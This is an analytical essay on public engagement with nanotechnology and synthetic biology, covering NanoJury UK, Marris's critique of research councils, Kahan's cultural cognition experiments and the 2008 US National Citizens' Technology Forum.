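Within days of the launch, a *Nature* editorial drew the boldest conclusion, that only die-hard opponents of technology saw nanotechnology as a serious threat to their values. Perhaps that was true, but a group of at most 25 people from one part of West Yorkshire could not show it. The critics had this kind of use in mind.

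### The missing reply

At the launch, Butt promised to put the recommendations to his group and report back on the outcome. He also lowered expectations, saying that such exercises would not determine policy by themselves but would offer "social intelligence on the wider environment in which policy is made".

The jurors pressed the government to say when it would next hold a citizens' jury or something similar, but its representative could not give a date. He pointed them instead to the Nanotechnology Engagement Group as a way to get their views into policy. That group, whose findings Gavelin and colleagues later wrote up, was there to record lessons from projects like the jury and had no power over policy. Working groups at the same event noticed that no part of government seemed to consider itself responsible for the jury's broader concerns, such as the direction of research spending.

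Singh reports that the trade department promised a reply "in the short term" but did not send one or explain why not. Gavelin and colleagues, writing in 2007, attribute the promise to Butt's group and say the reply had not yet arrived. These are almost certainly the same promise, and there is no sign that the government ever kept it.

Neglect seems a more likely explanation than a plan, though the result was the same for the jurors. Gavelin and colleagues found that civil servants lacked the time to deal with public engagement, and that some would take its results seriously only if they were "robust social research". The recommendations also concerned several departments, so no single office had to respond to them.

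The obvious remedy is to tie the exercise more closely to a decision-maker, as a few others did, but Gavelin and colleagues admit that securing a decision-maker's support may involve restricting what participants can discuss. The Royal Society and Royal Academy of Engineering's *Response to CST two-year review of progress on Government actions* (October 2006) called for ways to make sure that policy took account of dialogue, and recommended that policy-makers take a bigger part in setting the objectives. An official is more likely to answer a question that she helped to write, but a critic like Singh is also more likely to object to it. Nobody involved in NanoJury UK seems to have resolved this conflict.

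### How well the defence holds up

Rogers-Hayden and Pidgeon (2006), in *Reflecting upon the UK's Citizens' Jury on Nanotechnologies*, called the jury a successful first step and its recommendations balanced. Pidgeon had observed the sessions and spoke at the launch, where he praised the representative jury, the strong oversight panel and the direct link into government. He had served on the 2004 inquiry, so he had some stake in the first jury going well.

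The oversight panel is the best part of the defence. Its members came from rival interests and were responsible for balance and fairness, while a separate science panel checked the evidence for accuracy. Jones's account on Soft Machines shows that no single interest ran the project. He found it one of the most stressful things he had done in his career and wrote a resignation letter that he never sent. He thought the facilitators had immense power, and that the lead facilitator, Tom Wakeford, had strong political views that did not make life easy for scientists. Even so, the jurors came out in favour of nanotechnology, subject to safety. The people who controlled the witnesses and the room therefore did not simply get the answer they would have liked. But the panel could only balance the views of people who already agreed that nanotechnology was the subject.

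Defenders also point out that the jurors never called for a ban. The jurors had heard a committed advocate argue for a moratorium and did not recommend one. This weakens any reply that the organisers assumed nanotechnology would go ahead when they asked for recommendations on its future development in Britain. Other invited panels did oppose particular uses. The east London residents in the Nanodialogues recommended that nobody use nanoparticles on polluted ground until researchers knew more about the long-term effects.

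The defence was wrong about the direct link into government, and the critics were right. Pidgeon listed the link as a strength on the day Butt made his promise, but the promise came to nothing.

Their claim that sponsors use such events as proof of consent is harder to judge. Rogers-Hayden and Pidgeon, writing in a journal on nanotechnology law and business, told companies that the jury's verdict suggested they need not fear public engagement. That is a fair inference about how such discussions tend to go, but it also turned the jury's advice to government into reassurance for industry. But Singh does not name any decision that ministers defended by citing the jury, and the jury had little publicity value. Jones found a single perfunctory article in the national press and suspected that a hostile verdict would have attracted much more coverage. So people used the jury as a sign of public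 approval, but there is no evidence that this helped anyone push through something the public would have opposed.

### The public as a threat to synthetic biology

British synthetic biology is a better test of sponsors' motives than NanoJury UK, which had a mixture of sponsors, because a research council put its motive in writing. *The Construction of Imaginaries of the Public as a Threat to Synthetic Biology* (Marris, 2015) describes a 2009 document in which the council, the EPSRC, listed the field's strengths, weaknesses, opportunities and threats. The council named the main threat as "public perceptions and fears", which might obstruct research as they had with GM, and wrote in the next sentence that public engagement was forthcoming. It went on to co-sponsor the UK Synthetic Biology Dialogue of 2009–2010.

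Claire Marris, a social scientist who had spent five years among synthetic biologists and officials, called this attitude "synbiophobia-phobia", the fear of the public's fear of synthetic biology. She argues that institutions imagined the public as two groups, a passive mass whom scary headlines would turn against the field and good information would win back, and activists with fixed views who wanted to shut it down. In this view, neither group could have a reasonable objection to the purpose of the research.

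When Evolva's vanillin, a flavouring made with engineered yeast, became controversial in 2014, the company released a three-minute video about it. In the video, a scientist called Eve explains the technique to Joy, an invented member of the public who is suspicious of tinkering with yeast.

Members of the public seldom had any part in the decisions. Marris reports that the council leading British policy on synthetic biology included no lay people or representatives of social movements. It did include social scientists like her, and colleagues sometimes treated them as the public's representatives, a role most of them would have refused. Even their influence was limited. Marris and Jane Calvert, another social scientist, later described how the drafting of the national plan for the field narrowed and altered their contributions.

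Marris is most persuasive on what happened to the dialogue's results. The two research councils behind the dialogue hired a market research company, which brought together 129 people for three sessions totalling 14 hours. The discussions produced five questions about the research: what was its purpose, why did the researchers want to do it, what did they stand to gain, what else might it do, and how could they know they were right? Marris reads these as questions about who sets the research agenda and on what basis.

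But the organisers also had participants vote at the start and end of the day on whether various uses were useful or morally acceptable, and showed the results on a screen. The scientists in the room got the impression that the vote was the purpose of the day. The press release announced that most people supported the research with conditions, and institutions took the conditions to mean tighter risk regulation and attention to ethics later on. The institutions also treated the five questions as a request for scientists to prove their good intentions, which put researchers under more pressure to advertise grand benefits.

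Participants may also have heard a simplified version of the science. Marris and a colleague say in *The seeing watchmaker* that synthetic biologists discussed complexity and uncertainty quite openly among themselves, but said much less about them at official dialogues.

Her evidence is limited because it comes from documents she selected and from what she saw as a participant who disagreed with the people she was describing. One line in a planning document does not prove that everyone at the council thought the same way. *From experiments of concern to groups of concern* (2020) gives her some support, though, because it also found that the British approached the governance of synthetic biology through their memory of GM crops.

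The strongest point in the sponsors' favour is that the full report of the dialogue, including the five questions, was public. A council that wanted only to protect itself from criticism could have published the votes and left out the rest. An anxious sponsor may also hold a discussion that a confident one would have skipped, and participants can still say what they think. In this case they did, and anyone could check the councils' misreading against the report.

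## The case that early opinions depend on framing and values

Advocates of public engagement and their critics disagree about what sponsors did with people's opinions, but both assume that participants had opinions of their own. Some American survey researchers doubted this. People who have never thought about nanotechnology will usually still answer questions about it. In the sceptics' view, they make up their answers on the spot from the wording of the question, the apparent character of whoever supplies the information, and their existing feelings about business, government and risk. On this view, an official who takes those answers for considered opinions is misreading them.

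Political scientists had already made this complaint about polls in general. Priest and Greenhalgh cite Zaller and Feldman, who argued in 1992 that people often answer poll questions on subjects they have no formed attitude about.

In December 2006 a team led by Dan Kahan, a professor at Yale Law School, surveyed about 1,500 American adults, giving them only a neutral, two-sentence description of nanotechnology. Some 53 per cent had heard nothing about nanotechnology before and 28 per cent had heard just a little. Yet 89 per cent gave an opinion on whether its benefits would outweigh its risks, according to Kahan, Slovic and colleagues in *Affect, Values, and Nanotechnology Risk Perceptions*. The other 11 per cent were unsure, compared with 47 per cent in a Hart Research Associates poll a few months earlier. Kahan's team attributed the difference mainly to the description. If they are right,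 reading it led about a third of the public to form a view.

The team also asked people how nanotechnology made them feel, from "very bad" to "very good". Their answers predicted their judgement of risks and benefits better than anything else in the survey, with about twice the effect of prior knowledge. But the two questions may measure the same attitude, so this is weaker evidence than it looks.

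### Does knowledge bring support?

Polls had found more support for nanotechnology among people who were more familiar with it. *Study examines public attitudes on nanotechnology*, from the University of Wisconsin–Madison, describes a survey in which 59 per cent of people who were aware of nanotechnology supported it, compared with 28 per cent of those who were not. In Kahan's survey, 81 per cent of people who had heard "some" or "a lot" about it thought the benefits would outweigh the risks, compared with 47 per cent of the rest. Many commentators inferred that support would grow as awareness spread. *Cultural cognition of the risks and benefits of nanotechnology* (2008) calls this the familiarity hypothesis. It closely resembles the deficit model.

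People who learn about a new technology early are unusual. Kahan, Braman and colleagues (2008), in *The Future of Nanotechnology Risk Perceptions*, found that people familiar with nanotechnology also worried less about private gun ownership, mad cow disease, nuclear power, GM food, the internet, pornography and gay marriage. Learning about nanotechnology is unlikely to have changed their views on all these issues, so something else about them probably explains both their lower concern and their interest in nanotechnology. Men, white people, the well educated and people who dislike government interference were all more likely to have heard of it. The team estimated that a strongly individualistic white man with a doctorate had a 63 per cent chance of being familiar with nanotechnology, compared with 10 per cent for an African American who was otherwise average. In a Pew Charitable Trusts press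 release, *Nanotechnology* (2008), Kahan said the pollsters had been "confusing cause with effect".

Polls that gave people information and then asked again produced mixed results. In Hart's 2008 poll, the share of people with no opinion fell from 48 to 9 per cent after they received information. The share who expected more benefit than risk rose from 20 to 30 per cent, but the share who expected more risk than benefit rose from 6 to 23 per cent. *Current research on public perceptions of nanotechnology*, a review, describes how Smiley Smith and colleagues reanalysed Hart's 2006 poll. They found that after reading a few paragraphs, men, Republicans and people educated beyond high school were more likely than others to move from having no view to expecting more benefit than risk. *Perceptions of risk from nanotechnologies and trust in stakeholders*, which reports an Australian survey from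 2013, cites a later review of the surveys that also found inconsistent evidence on how familiarity relates to attitudes.

### Balanced information and divided readers

Kahan's alternative was cultural cognition, the tendency to judge risks according to one's values about how society should be ordered. The theory borrows from the anthropologist Mary Douglas and places people on two scales. One runs from hierarchs, who are comfortable with a society in which rank, sex or class affects what people get, to egalitarians, who are not. The other runs from individualists, who think people should look after themselves without interference, to communitarians, who think society should meet everyone's basic needs, even if that limits individual choice somewhat. The survey measured these outlooks by asking people how much they agreed with statements such as "The government interferes far too much in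 our everyday lives".

According to the theory, people find it easier to believe that something they admire is safe. Individualists admire markets, and a serious industrial risk may require the government to restrict a market, so they are inclined to doubt such risks. Egalitarians who already blame industry for inequality are inclined to believe the risks are real. Hierarchs should side with individualists, because complaints about technological danger challenge the people in charge, and communitarians should side with egalitarians.

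The team tested this in the same December 2006 survey of 1,862 people. About 1,500 read only the two-sentence description. The other 350 or so also read a paragraph on benefits, such as stain-resistant clothing, faster computers and better medical treatment, and a paragraph on risks, such as harm from breathing in particles and invisible monitoring devices that might threaten privacy. Everyone then rated the balance of risks and benefits from 1 (risks greatly outweigh benefits) to 4 (benefits greatly outweigh risks).

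| Group | Description only | Balanced information |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 2.66 | 2.65 |
| Hierarchs | 2.64 | 2.72 |
| Egalitarians | 2.67 | 2.58 |
| Individualists | 2.62 | 2.73 |
| Communitarians | 2.70 | 2.54 |

Newcomers who read about the subject did not view it more favorably than those who did not, although the familiarity hypothesis implies they would. Their average was 2.51 without the information and 2.50 with it. The four value groups were close together without the information and further apart with it, in the directions the theory predicted. The study compared separate groups of people because, as Kahan's team pointed out, someone who answers the same question twice may change the second answer to look open-minded. Hart's before-and-after polls have this weakness.

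The shifts were small, between 0.08 and 0.16 on a scale with a range of three points, and they are based on about 350 readers whom the team divided several ways. Individualists and communitarians diverged by a statistically significant amount, but hierarchs and egalitarians did not. The test was one-sided, which is more lenient because it assumes the direction of the effect in advance.

### What a flat average can hide

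*Biased Assimilation, Polarization, and Cultural Credibility* (Braman, Kahan and colleagues, 2008) describes a second experiment, run in the summer of 2007 with about 1,600 adults, some 92 per cent of whom had heard little or nothing about nanotechnology. In the first stage, about 400 people read two opposed arguments instead of neutral information, and another 400 read neither argument. One argument said that companies should wait until scientists had investigated and resolved the risks before developing commercial products. The other said that the government could study and monitor the industry as it grew, but that restrictions would frighten off investment and deprive society of the benefits. The team scored both groups' concern from 1 to 6, with a higher score meaning more worry about risks relative to benefits.

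Average worry was 3.64 among people who did not read the arguments and 3.66 among those who did. Without the arguments, individualists averaged 3.66 and communitarians 3.63, so communitarians were 0.03 less worried. With them, individualists averaged 3.57 and communitarians 3.76, so communitarians were 0.19 more worried. The difference between the two groups therefore shifted by 0.22.

This did not show up in the average because the two halves of the sample moved in opposite directions by nearly equal amounts, about −0.10 and +0.12. A sponsor who compared averages before and after an information campaign would conclude that it had done nothing, even though it had started to divide the audience. Annual polls that report only national figures can miss a split in the same way.

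A flat average may also mean that there was no effect and that the differences between groups are noise. Noise is a less likely explanation for the split between individualists and communitarians, which appeared in both experiments. Other differences were less consistent. Hierarchs and egalitarians diverged by only 0.06 in the second experiment, which was not significant. Liberals and conservatives swapped places in the first experiment but hardly moved relative to each other in the second.

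When the team controlled for many characteristics at once, neither of the two cultural scales had a significant effect among people who had read the arguments, while general worry about global warming and nuclear power had a clear effect. Such worry may partly result from a person's values, so controlling for it could remove some of the effect of those values. But the results fit at least as well with the simpler explanation that people who worry about the environment also worry about new technologies.

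### Who makes the argument

In the second stage, another 800 people read the same two arguments, but each now came from a fictional policy expert with a photograph and a list of books. The team had already tested, on other people, which values each expert seemed to hold. One expert had supposedly written *Why Big Government Doesn't Work*, and another *People Before Profit! Fixing Corporate America*.

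| Who argued for waiting | Who argued for going ahead | Gap between hierarchs and egalitarians |
|---|---|---|
| Egalitarian expert | Hierarchical expert | Wider than with no named experts |
| Hierarchical expert | Egalitarian expert | Reversed, with egalitarians seeing more benefit than hierarchs |
| Either kind | Either kind | Almost none |

The pattern was similar but weaker for individualists and communitarians. Swapping the experts shrank the gap between them without reversing it. Braman and colleagues concluded that a first reaction to a new risk is not very robust, and that people give more weight to the position of an expert who seems to share their values. People may assume that the expert knows more than they do, or they may take the position as a sign of what people like them believe. The team acknowledged that experts are unlikely to swap sides so neatly outside a laboratory,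 but thought both sides could have a mixture of experts.

This matters for the choice of witnesses for a citizens' jury. A member of NanoJury UK who disliked campaigners could have discounted the ETC Group's case for a moratorium because of who made it. If the experiment is a guide, balancing positions is not enough when every cautious witness comes from the same recognisable camp. However, jurors in Halifax could question the witnesses, while participants in the experiment saw only a photograph, some book titles and a paragraph.

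### Which use comes first

Other experiments kept the messenger constant and changed the emphasis. Cobb (2005), in *Framing Effects on Public Opinion about Nanotechnology*, used a 2004 telephone survey that had 1,536 respondents, according to NISE Net. *Current research on public perceptions of nanotechnology* describes what is apparently the same experiment. Each respondent heard one of ten descriptions, some covering only risks and some only benefits, and these one-sided versions changed how people saw the balance of risks and benefits. Cobb found the effects consistent but not especially large. Specific risks and benefits influenced people more than general claims about the merits of science did.

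Kahan's team ran its framing experiment in April 2008 with 1,600 adults. *Toward a Comprehensive Strategy for Nanotechnology Risk Communication* (Kahan and Rejeski, 2009) includes the results. Everyone read an invented newspaper story with the same balanced box of facts. Only the headline and the first and last paragraphs differed, and each version featured one use of nanotechnology. The team again scored concern from 1 to 6.

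| Use the story emphasised | Average concern |
|---|---|
| Consumer goods | 3.06 |
| Helping the government monitor industrial pollution | 3.13 |
| New markets for firms that clean up the environment | 3.17 |
| Detecting biological and chemical weapons | 3.26 |

The team expected the consumer story to please people who like markets and the pollution story to annoy them, and the reverse for egalitarian communitarians. The first prediction was right. Among white men with hierarchical and individualistic values, average concern was 2.74 for the consumer story and 3.18 for the pollution story, although fewer than 80 such men read each one. Egalitarian communitarians scored 3.03 and 3.01, so the pollution story did not reassure them, even though it was written to suit their values.

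Two other predictions failed. The team wrote the story about clean-up firms to appeal to both camps, and it appealed to neither. They expected the weapons story to divide hierarchs from individualists, but it did not. The uses that would make people safer left readers more worried about nanotechnology than the consumer goods did. Kahan and his colleagues suspected that vivid mentions of arsenic in groundwater and biological attacks had made readers anxious, and that this anxiety spread to nanotechnology. They came up with this explanation after seeing the results, so it is still a guess. Similarly, *Current research on public perceptions of nanotechnology* describes a survey in which Michael Siegrist found that people were less attracted to food with a health benefit from nanotechnology than to the ordinary version.

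Kahan and Rejeski mention a 2008 experiment by Schütz and Wiedemann, in which people's judgments of the risks depended on whether the story was about multinational companies or small and medium-sized ones, but not on whether it stressed benefits to health, the economy or the environment. The second result is hard to reconcile with the workshops in Santa Barbara and Cardiff, where opinion depended heavily on the application. The experiment fits better with the British finding that people ask who will be in charge of a technology and whether to trust them.

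Kahan and Rejeski called the influence of the featured use large and "at this point largely unpredictable". "Large" overstates it, since the four averages lie within 0.20 of each other on a scale five points long. They were fair to call it unpredictable, though, and that is a problem for anyone who hopes to use framing to steer opinion.

### How far the results carry

These experiments were all brief, and Kahan's first survey took about ten minutes to complete online. Participants could not ask questions, hear other people's views or take time to reflect. Only evidence from real groups can show whether several days of discussion and questioning polarise people in the same way. It is also hard to predict larger effects from the small ones produced by two paragraphs of text. Kahan thought that polarisation would be worse outside the laboratory, because people there choose the sources that suit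 them. But people who do hear about nanotechnology there get far more than two paragraphs, from more than one side, and most people never hear about it at all.

The experiments came with a forecast. In 2009 Kahan and Rejeski judged nanotechnology "poised to go down the same path" as nuclear power and GM food, although they did not think conflict was inevitable. Two years later, Priest and Greenhalgh found no sign of polarisation in national polls. The forecast depended on people learning more about nanotechnology, and they did not. In Hart's polls, 30 per cent had heard some or a lot about it in 2006 and 31 per cent in 2009. The mechanism may therefore be sound even though the forecast was wrong. But an experiment that gives people information cannot show officials whether the public will ever come across it.

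Priest and Greenhalgh also questioned whether early opinions are as flimsy as the sceptics thought. They recruited 76 people in South Carolina through a business club, churches, an environmental group, a day care centre and a cancer charity, and surveyed them four times between the summer of 2007 and late 2009. Among the 34 who stayed to the end, none of 22 ratings of benefits, risks and the need for regulation changed significantly. The environmentalists at first saw somewhat less benefit than the others, but the gap had closed by the end. Priest and Greenhalgh concluded that ordinary people can form reasonable and stable opinions about an unfamiliar technology. They argued that someone who sees both risks and benefits may be weighing the two, and that the known faults of polls are a reason to distrust polls, not the public.

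The study is limited evidence because it followed only 34 volunteers, who were better educated and better off than those who dropped out. As Priest and Greenhalgh admit, the long opening interviews may also have helped people settle their views. The result does less to undermine the sceptics than it seems, because people's answers can be stable without having much to do with nanotechnology itself. If people base their opinion of nanotechnology on a general outlook on technology and business, their answers will stay the same as long as that outlook does, at least until someone they trust takes a side.

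*The Evolving Field of Risk Communication*, a review, reports the criticism that Kahan's theory lacks a clear definition of culture and conflates it with values, worldviews and political ideology. The survey items do look a lot like political opinions. But individualists and communitarians diverged in the second experiment when liberals and conservatives did not, so the scales seem to measure something that political labels don't.

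These experiments all concerned nanotechnology, and opinion on synthetic biology may divide along different lines. Priest and Greenhalgh note that the share of Americans who had heard some or a lot about synthetic biology rose from 9 to 22 per cent between 2008 and 2009. Kahan and his colleagues say that on questions of social deviance, hierarchs and communitarians line up against egalitarians and individualists. Synthetic biology could divide people in that way if they saw it mainly as an offence against the natural order, or in the same way as nanotechnology if they saw it mainly as an industrial hazard. An organiser who assumed either pattern might choose the wrong mix of witnesses.

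### Distortion or legitimate disagreement

Even if values shape early opinions, those opinions can still be useful to policy-makers, because democratic decisions are supposed to reflect what people value. Braman and colleagues argue that people will reasonably weigh the benefits and risks of nanotechnology differently, and that politics exists to settle such differences. But they add that everyone has an interest in working from the best evidence, and that cultural cognition does harm when it stops people from recognising that evidence.

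The distinction is sensible, but it cannot be applied to the experiments' results. The concern score in the second experiment combined seven statements. One, that the risks of nanotechnology are likely to be very large, is close to a factual claim. Another, that the government should prohibit commercial development until there have been studies of how to control the risks, is a policy. A communitarian who supports that policy more strongly after reading both arguments has not necessarily misread anything. Even judging whether benefits outweigh risks requires people to weigh better sunscreen against a threat to privacy, which toxicology cannot settle.

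There was also no correct answer to judge people's opinions against. Kahan and Rejeski say that nobody honest could have a firm view on the size of the risks, because the research was only beginning. With so little evidence, people have to rely on something else, and their experience of how companies and regulators behave is not a bad guide.

In December 2006 Berkeley, California, became the first American government body to regulate nanotechnology. Its hazardous waste director had begun by asking the University of California, "What the heck is a nanoparticle?" The city only required companies to report how they would handle and contain nanoparticles. Kahan's team presented the decision as a snap judgement and suspected that Berkeley's egalitarian and communitarian leanings explained it. But asking for information is reasonable when there isn't any, and a person with quite different values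 might have voted for the same rule.

The effect of the messenger is harder to defend. In the experiment the arguments stayed the same, but people's judgements of the whole technology changed with the experts' photographs and book titles. Trusting an expert who seems to share your values is reasonable if you can't judge the evidence yourself, but an official who had asked these people whether to suspend development would have got different answers depending on how the experts were presented. People's reasons, such as a dislike of untested products or of government control, probably lasted longer, and those are what an official can most safely use from people who have only just learned about a subject.

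## What deliberation did to participants' views

The panellists of the National Citizens' Technology Forum, held in the United States in March 2008, had a month to make up their minds, unlike the people in the survey experiments. They answered the same survey before and after, so the forum is probably the best record of how learning and discussion affected opinions about nanotechnology.

### How the forum worked

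Arizona State University's Center for Nanotechnology in Society ran the forum with federal research money, and Patrick Hamlett and Michael Cobb of North Carolina State University designed it. Universities in Atlanta, Berkeley, Durham (New Hampshire), Golden (Colorado), Madison (Wisconsin) and Tempe (Arizona) advertised for panellists. More than 350 people applied. The organisers selected 89, of whom 85 came to the first meeting. Hamlett, Cobb and Guston (2008) report in *National Citizens' Technology Forum* that 74 finished.

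The subject was human enhancement, meaning the use of nanotechnology, biotechnology, computing and brain science to extend what people can do. The 61-page briefing included fictional scenes set in the future. In one, a brain chip feeds its owner information overnight, but the owner needs a magnetic cage around the head to sleep properly. In another, a device tracks proteins in the body to catch disease before symptoms appear.

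Each panel met for a weekend at the start of the month. All six then joined nine two-hour online sessions, in which they typed comments and questioned five academic experts. On a final weekend, each panel wrote a report that all its members could accept. Participants who completed everything received $500. All six reports called for effective regulation and better public information, and five prioritized treating disease over enhancement.

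### What changed

The survey asked panellists to compare the risks and benefits of using nanotechnology for human enhancement. Cobb reports the results for the 85 people who started and the 68 who answered at the end.

| View | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| No opinion | 55% | 3% |
| Risks exceed benefits | 6% | 28% |
| Risks equal benefits | 16% | 23% |
| Benefits exceed risks | 23% | 46% |

The main change was that people formed opinions. The share of participants who thought the risks were greater and the share who thought the benefits were greater both rose by 22 to 23 points, and Cobb found no statistically significant net shift. But the first group started out much smaller, so its share of people with an opinion rose from about 13 to 29 per cent, while the second group's slipped from about 51 to 47 per cent. Participants who had an opinion at the end were therefore somewhat warier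 than the minority who had one at the start.

Opinions on particular uses changed more clearly.

| Application | Oppose, before → after | Support, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Implants that send information from one brain to another | 30% → 51% | 31% → 11% |
| Brain enhancements that supply information during sleep | 27% → 40% | 37% → 26% |
| Drugs that stop prisoners from escaping | 41% → 51% | 34% → 26% |
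| Bionic eyes that magnify and zoom | 14% → 36% | 32% → 29% |
| Implants that detect disease early | 1% → 3% | 89% → 89% |

The shifts on the two brain technologies and the bionic eyes were statistically significant. Support for bionic eyes barely moved, and the opposition came mostly from people who had been undecided. Support for links between brains fell by about two-thirds after the panellists deliberated. The National Science Foundation's study had listed this kind of device as a benefit, and Wilsdon and Willis had asked who wanted it.

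Participants' opinions followed a pattern, though sceptics would expect fairly arbitrary opinions on such an unfamiliar subject. People preferred medical uses to others, and Cobb notes that national polls show the same preference. The six panels also moved in the same direction on all five applications, except that the Californian panel became more favourable to drugging prisoners. This agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because all six panels had read the same briefing and attended the same online sessions. For example, the scene with the magnetic cage could have put people off brain chips in every city.

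Panellists also learned a good deal. They answered about four of six factual questions correctly beforehand and more than five afterwards. Cobb also calculated a stricter score that gave no credit for lucky guesses, subtracted a point for each confident wrong answer and added an extra point for each very confident right one. On that scale, from −6 to 12, the average rose from 3.7 to 9.0.

Yet neither score explained people's opinions or how they changed. This is only modest further evidence against the deficit model, because the questions were largely about definitions, such as what "nanotechnology" refers to and what a "transhumanist" is (someone who favours using technology to move beyond human limits). Knowing these definitions gives nobody a reason to want or refuse a bionic eye. Cobb suspected this and recommended that future surveys test the kinds of knowledge that ought to affect opinion.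 Until one does, it is unclear whether the panellists' factual knowledge mattered little or the survey tested the wrong facts.

### Two headlines from one forum

In 2008 the organisers' university told the press that learning about these technologies makes people more "worried and cautious". North Carolina State University's *Study Shows Increased Education on Nanotech, Human Enhancement Increases Public Concerns* reports that the share of participants who were at least somewhat certain that the benefits outweighed the risks fell from 82 per cent beforehand to 66 per cent afterwards. Three years later, Cobb's article emphasised that hearing about risks does not inevitably turn people against a technology, and that nearly half the panel now expected more benefit than risk.

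Hamlett and colleagues report two results from the same people in the same month, and the results differ because the questions were different. At the start, most people chose "no opinion" when that was one of the options in a question comparing risks and benefits. But when the question was how certain they were that the benefits would be greater, most said they were at least somewhat certain. If both results are percentages of the whole panel, at least 37 per cent of it gave both answers.

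This is good evidence for the sceptics about the first survey. Many people had a vague goodwill towards technology, which showed up as confidence on one question and as no opinion on the other. The month of discussion replaced some of that goodwill with definite views, including unfavourable ones. A press officer would report this change as a loss of confidence or as people making up their minds, depending on which question they took as the baseline.

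Leaving out undecided people can also make a shift in opinion look larger. Hamlett and colleagues report that support for making insurers pay for most enhancements fell from 74 to 55 per cent, but in Cobb's table it fell only from 40 to 38 per cent. Excluding everyone who was unsure from Cobb's figures reproduces the larger ones to within a point. The main change was that the share who thought individuals should pay rose from 14 to 32 per cent, with most of the increase matched by a fall in the number of undecided people.

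Hamlett and colleagues report that worry about enhancement rose from 65 to 80 per cent while hope stayed at 98 per cent, so only worry appears to have grown. Powell, Colin and colleagues (2010), in *Imagining Ordinary Citizens?*, give the answers from the five panels outside Madison and include people who had "no feelings". On that basis, the share who were at least a little worried doubled from 40 to 80 per cent, the share who were at least a little hopeful rose from 65 to 94 per cent, and most people ended up with both feelings.

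Support for government spending on enhancement research also fell, from 7.3 to 6.3 on an 11-point scale, the largest drop among the five kinds of spending in the survey. The university's message was therefore accurate, but "worried" describes only half of what happened, and a research funder who read only the press release would have been needlessly alarmed.

### Did the groups polarise?

Cass Sunstein, an American legal scholar and critic of deliberation, argued that discussion tends to push a group further in the direction it already leans. This happens, he argued, because the larger side produces more arguments and members of the smaller side give way to social pressure, whether or not the arguments are any good.

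Cobb checked each of the six panels for two signs of polarisation. The panel's average opinion should move further from the middle of the scale, on the side where it began, and its members' answers should bunch more closely together. Cobb looked for these signs in answers to three questions, which asked whether risks exceeded benefits, how worried people were, and how hopeful they were. Each used a three-point scale with 2 as the midpoint.

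Only six of the 18 comparisons went the way Sunstein's theory predicts, none by a statistically significant amount. Four of the six were small increases in hope. The only significant change was in Colorado, where a panel that had leaned towards seeing more risk ended up leaning the other way. Answers to any one question converged at two sites at most. Cobb concluded that social pressure was not the reason people changed their minds.

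That conclusion is too strong. Only 6 to 14 people at each site answered each question, so only a very large shift could have reached significance, and the change in worry at the Californian site rests on three people. The worry scale was also odd, because its midpoint was "a little worried" rather than a neutral answer. In New Hampshire, the average rose from 1.8 to 2.2, which Cobb counted as movement away from the group's original lean. But nearly everybody in that group was already a little worried, so their becoming more worried is arguably just what Sunstein predicted.

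There also seems to be a mistake about Madison. Cobb reports that the panel's average on risks and benefits fell from 2.5 to 2.1, towards the middle, but Powell and colleagues' counts give an average of 2.1 before and 2.5 after. If their counts are right, the panel moved further towards the side it already favoured, and its members' answers became more alike. Eight of the 14 members ended up expecting more benefit than risk, and only one expected more risk. At the other five sites, 43 per cent expected more benefit and 33 per cent more risk.

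One panel of 14 does not overturn the general finding, and a group can also become more united because its majority had better arguments. On the fairest reading, nobody found a strong or regular shift towards extremes. The organisers had designed the forum to prevent one, with facilitators, balanced reading and online contact between distant panels, so the result is weak evidence about unsupervised arguments. Cobb adds that the panellists may have cared too little about the subject to put pressure on each other, and that a forum on stem cells might go differently.

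Cobb's test also doesn't show whether people with different values move apart, the question in Kahan's experiments. It compares each panel with its own starting point, so it would miss two halves of a panel moving apart. The panels were also poorly suited to testing for such a split because so few of their members were conservative.

### Who counted as an ordinary citizen

About 44 per cent of the panellists were Democrats and 9 per cent Republicans, compared with 36 and 27 per cent of Americans. The organisers tried to recruit more Republicans and failed. Almost a third of the panellists had been to graduate school, compared with 9 per cent of the population. The panels came much closer to the country on sex, race and age, but Hamlett and colleagues were overoptimistic in calling the outcome a "truly national" assessment. The panellists were also volunteers, and the advertisement asked for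 paid participants in a university research project. At one site, at least half came from an existing list of people willing to take part in paid research.

Some participants also dropped out before the final survey. They were almost all white, and disproportionately wealthy and highly educated. Cobb points out that this left a more diverse group, but some of the before-and-after percentages therefore compare slightly different sets of people. If educated people are more favourable to new technology, as the polls on nanotechnology suggested, their departure would have made the remaining panel look a little more cautious even if nobody had changed their mind.

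The more serious weakness is the lack of a control group. Cobb acknowledges that panellists may have changed their views because they were looking forward to the event or because they talked to friends. Without a control group, researchers cannot separate the effect of the discussion from these influences or from the effect of the reading.

Powell and colleagues also questioned what the organisers meant by "ordinary". The forum's handbook described ordinary citizens as people "without advanced degrees or experience in science and engineering". Organisers were to exclude anyone who worked for or had significant investments in a business involved with the technology, and active members of groups that had taken a public position on it. The aim was to keep out people who would come to persuade others rather than listen.

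In practice, 14 of the people selected said that they worked for such a business, and one belonged to an advocacy group. Three Madison panellists worked in related fields, and another was a journalist who had written a long article on the risks of nanotechnology. The organisers had apparently left it unclear who was supposed to apply the rules, and a site with few applicants took everyone. Powell and colleagues suspected that environmental activists would have attracted more attention than industry employees did, but they could not prove it because hardly any activists got in. The rules clearly let in many more industry employees than members of advocacy groups.

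The rules themselves create a difficulty. A month-long forum on a futuristic technology attracts people who are interested in it, and they tend to have opinions. Excluding them would make the panel less informed and remove those most likely to challenge an expert, but including them makes it harder to treat the results as the public's view. The forum tried to be both an opinion survey and a panel of advisers.

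### What panellists thought of the organisers

Powell, Delborne and Colin (2011), in *Beyond Engagement Exercises*, drew on interviews with the 14 Madison panellists, transcripts of the online sessions and their own observation of the meetings. One interview recording was lost, but the other 13 panellists all said they had felt heard and comfortable in the face-to-face meetings. Only five said so without qualification about the online sessions, which many found chaotic. Across all six sites, the share who preferred meeting in person rose from 33 to 70 per cent.

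The sharpest dispute was over the agenda. In two of the online sessions, panellists made more than 40 comments or questions about the environment, health and safety. They asked how factory workers might breathe in particles and where the waste would go. Moderators repeatedly told them these matters were too broad or off the topic of human enhancement. A Native American panellist from Tempe asked what would happen to tribal clinics that rely on traditional medicines if pollution spoiled the land where the plants grew. When the moderators pressed on, the panellist wrote, "I give up trying to explain".

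This is a rare recorded example of organisers' framing shaping a discussion. People deciding whether to support a technology have good reason to ask about its waste, although the forum had a stated subject and moderators have to keep a typed conversation among dozens of people under control. Powell and colleagues asked the national organisers why they had ruled these questions out and received no reply.

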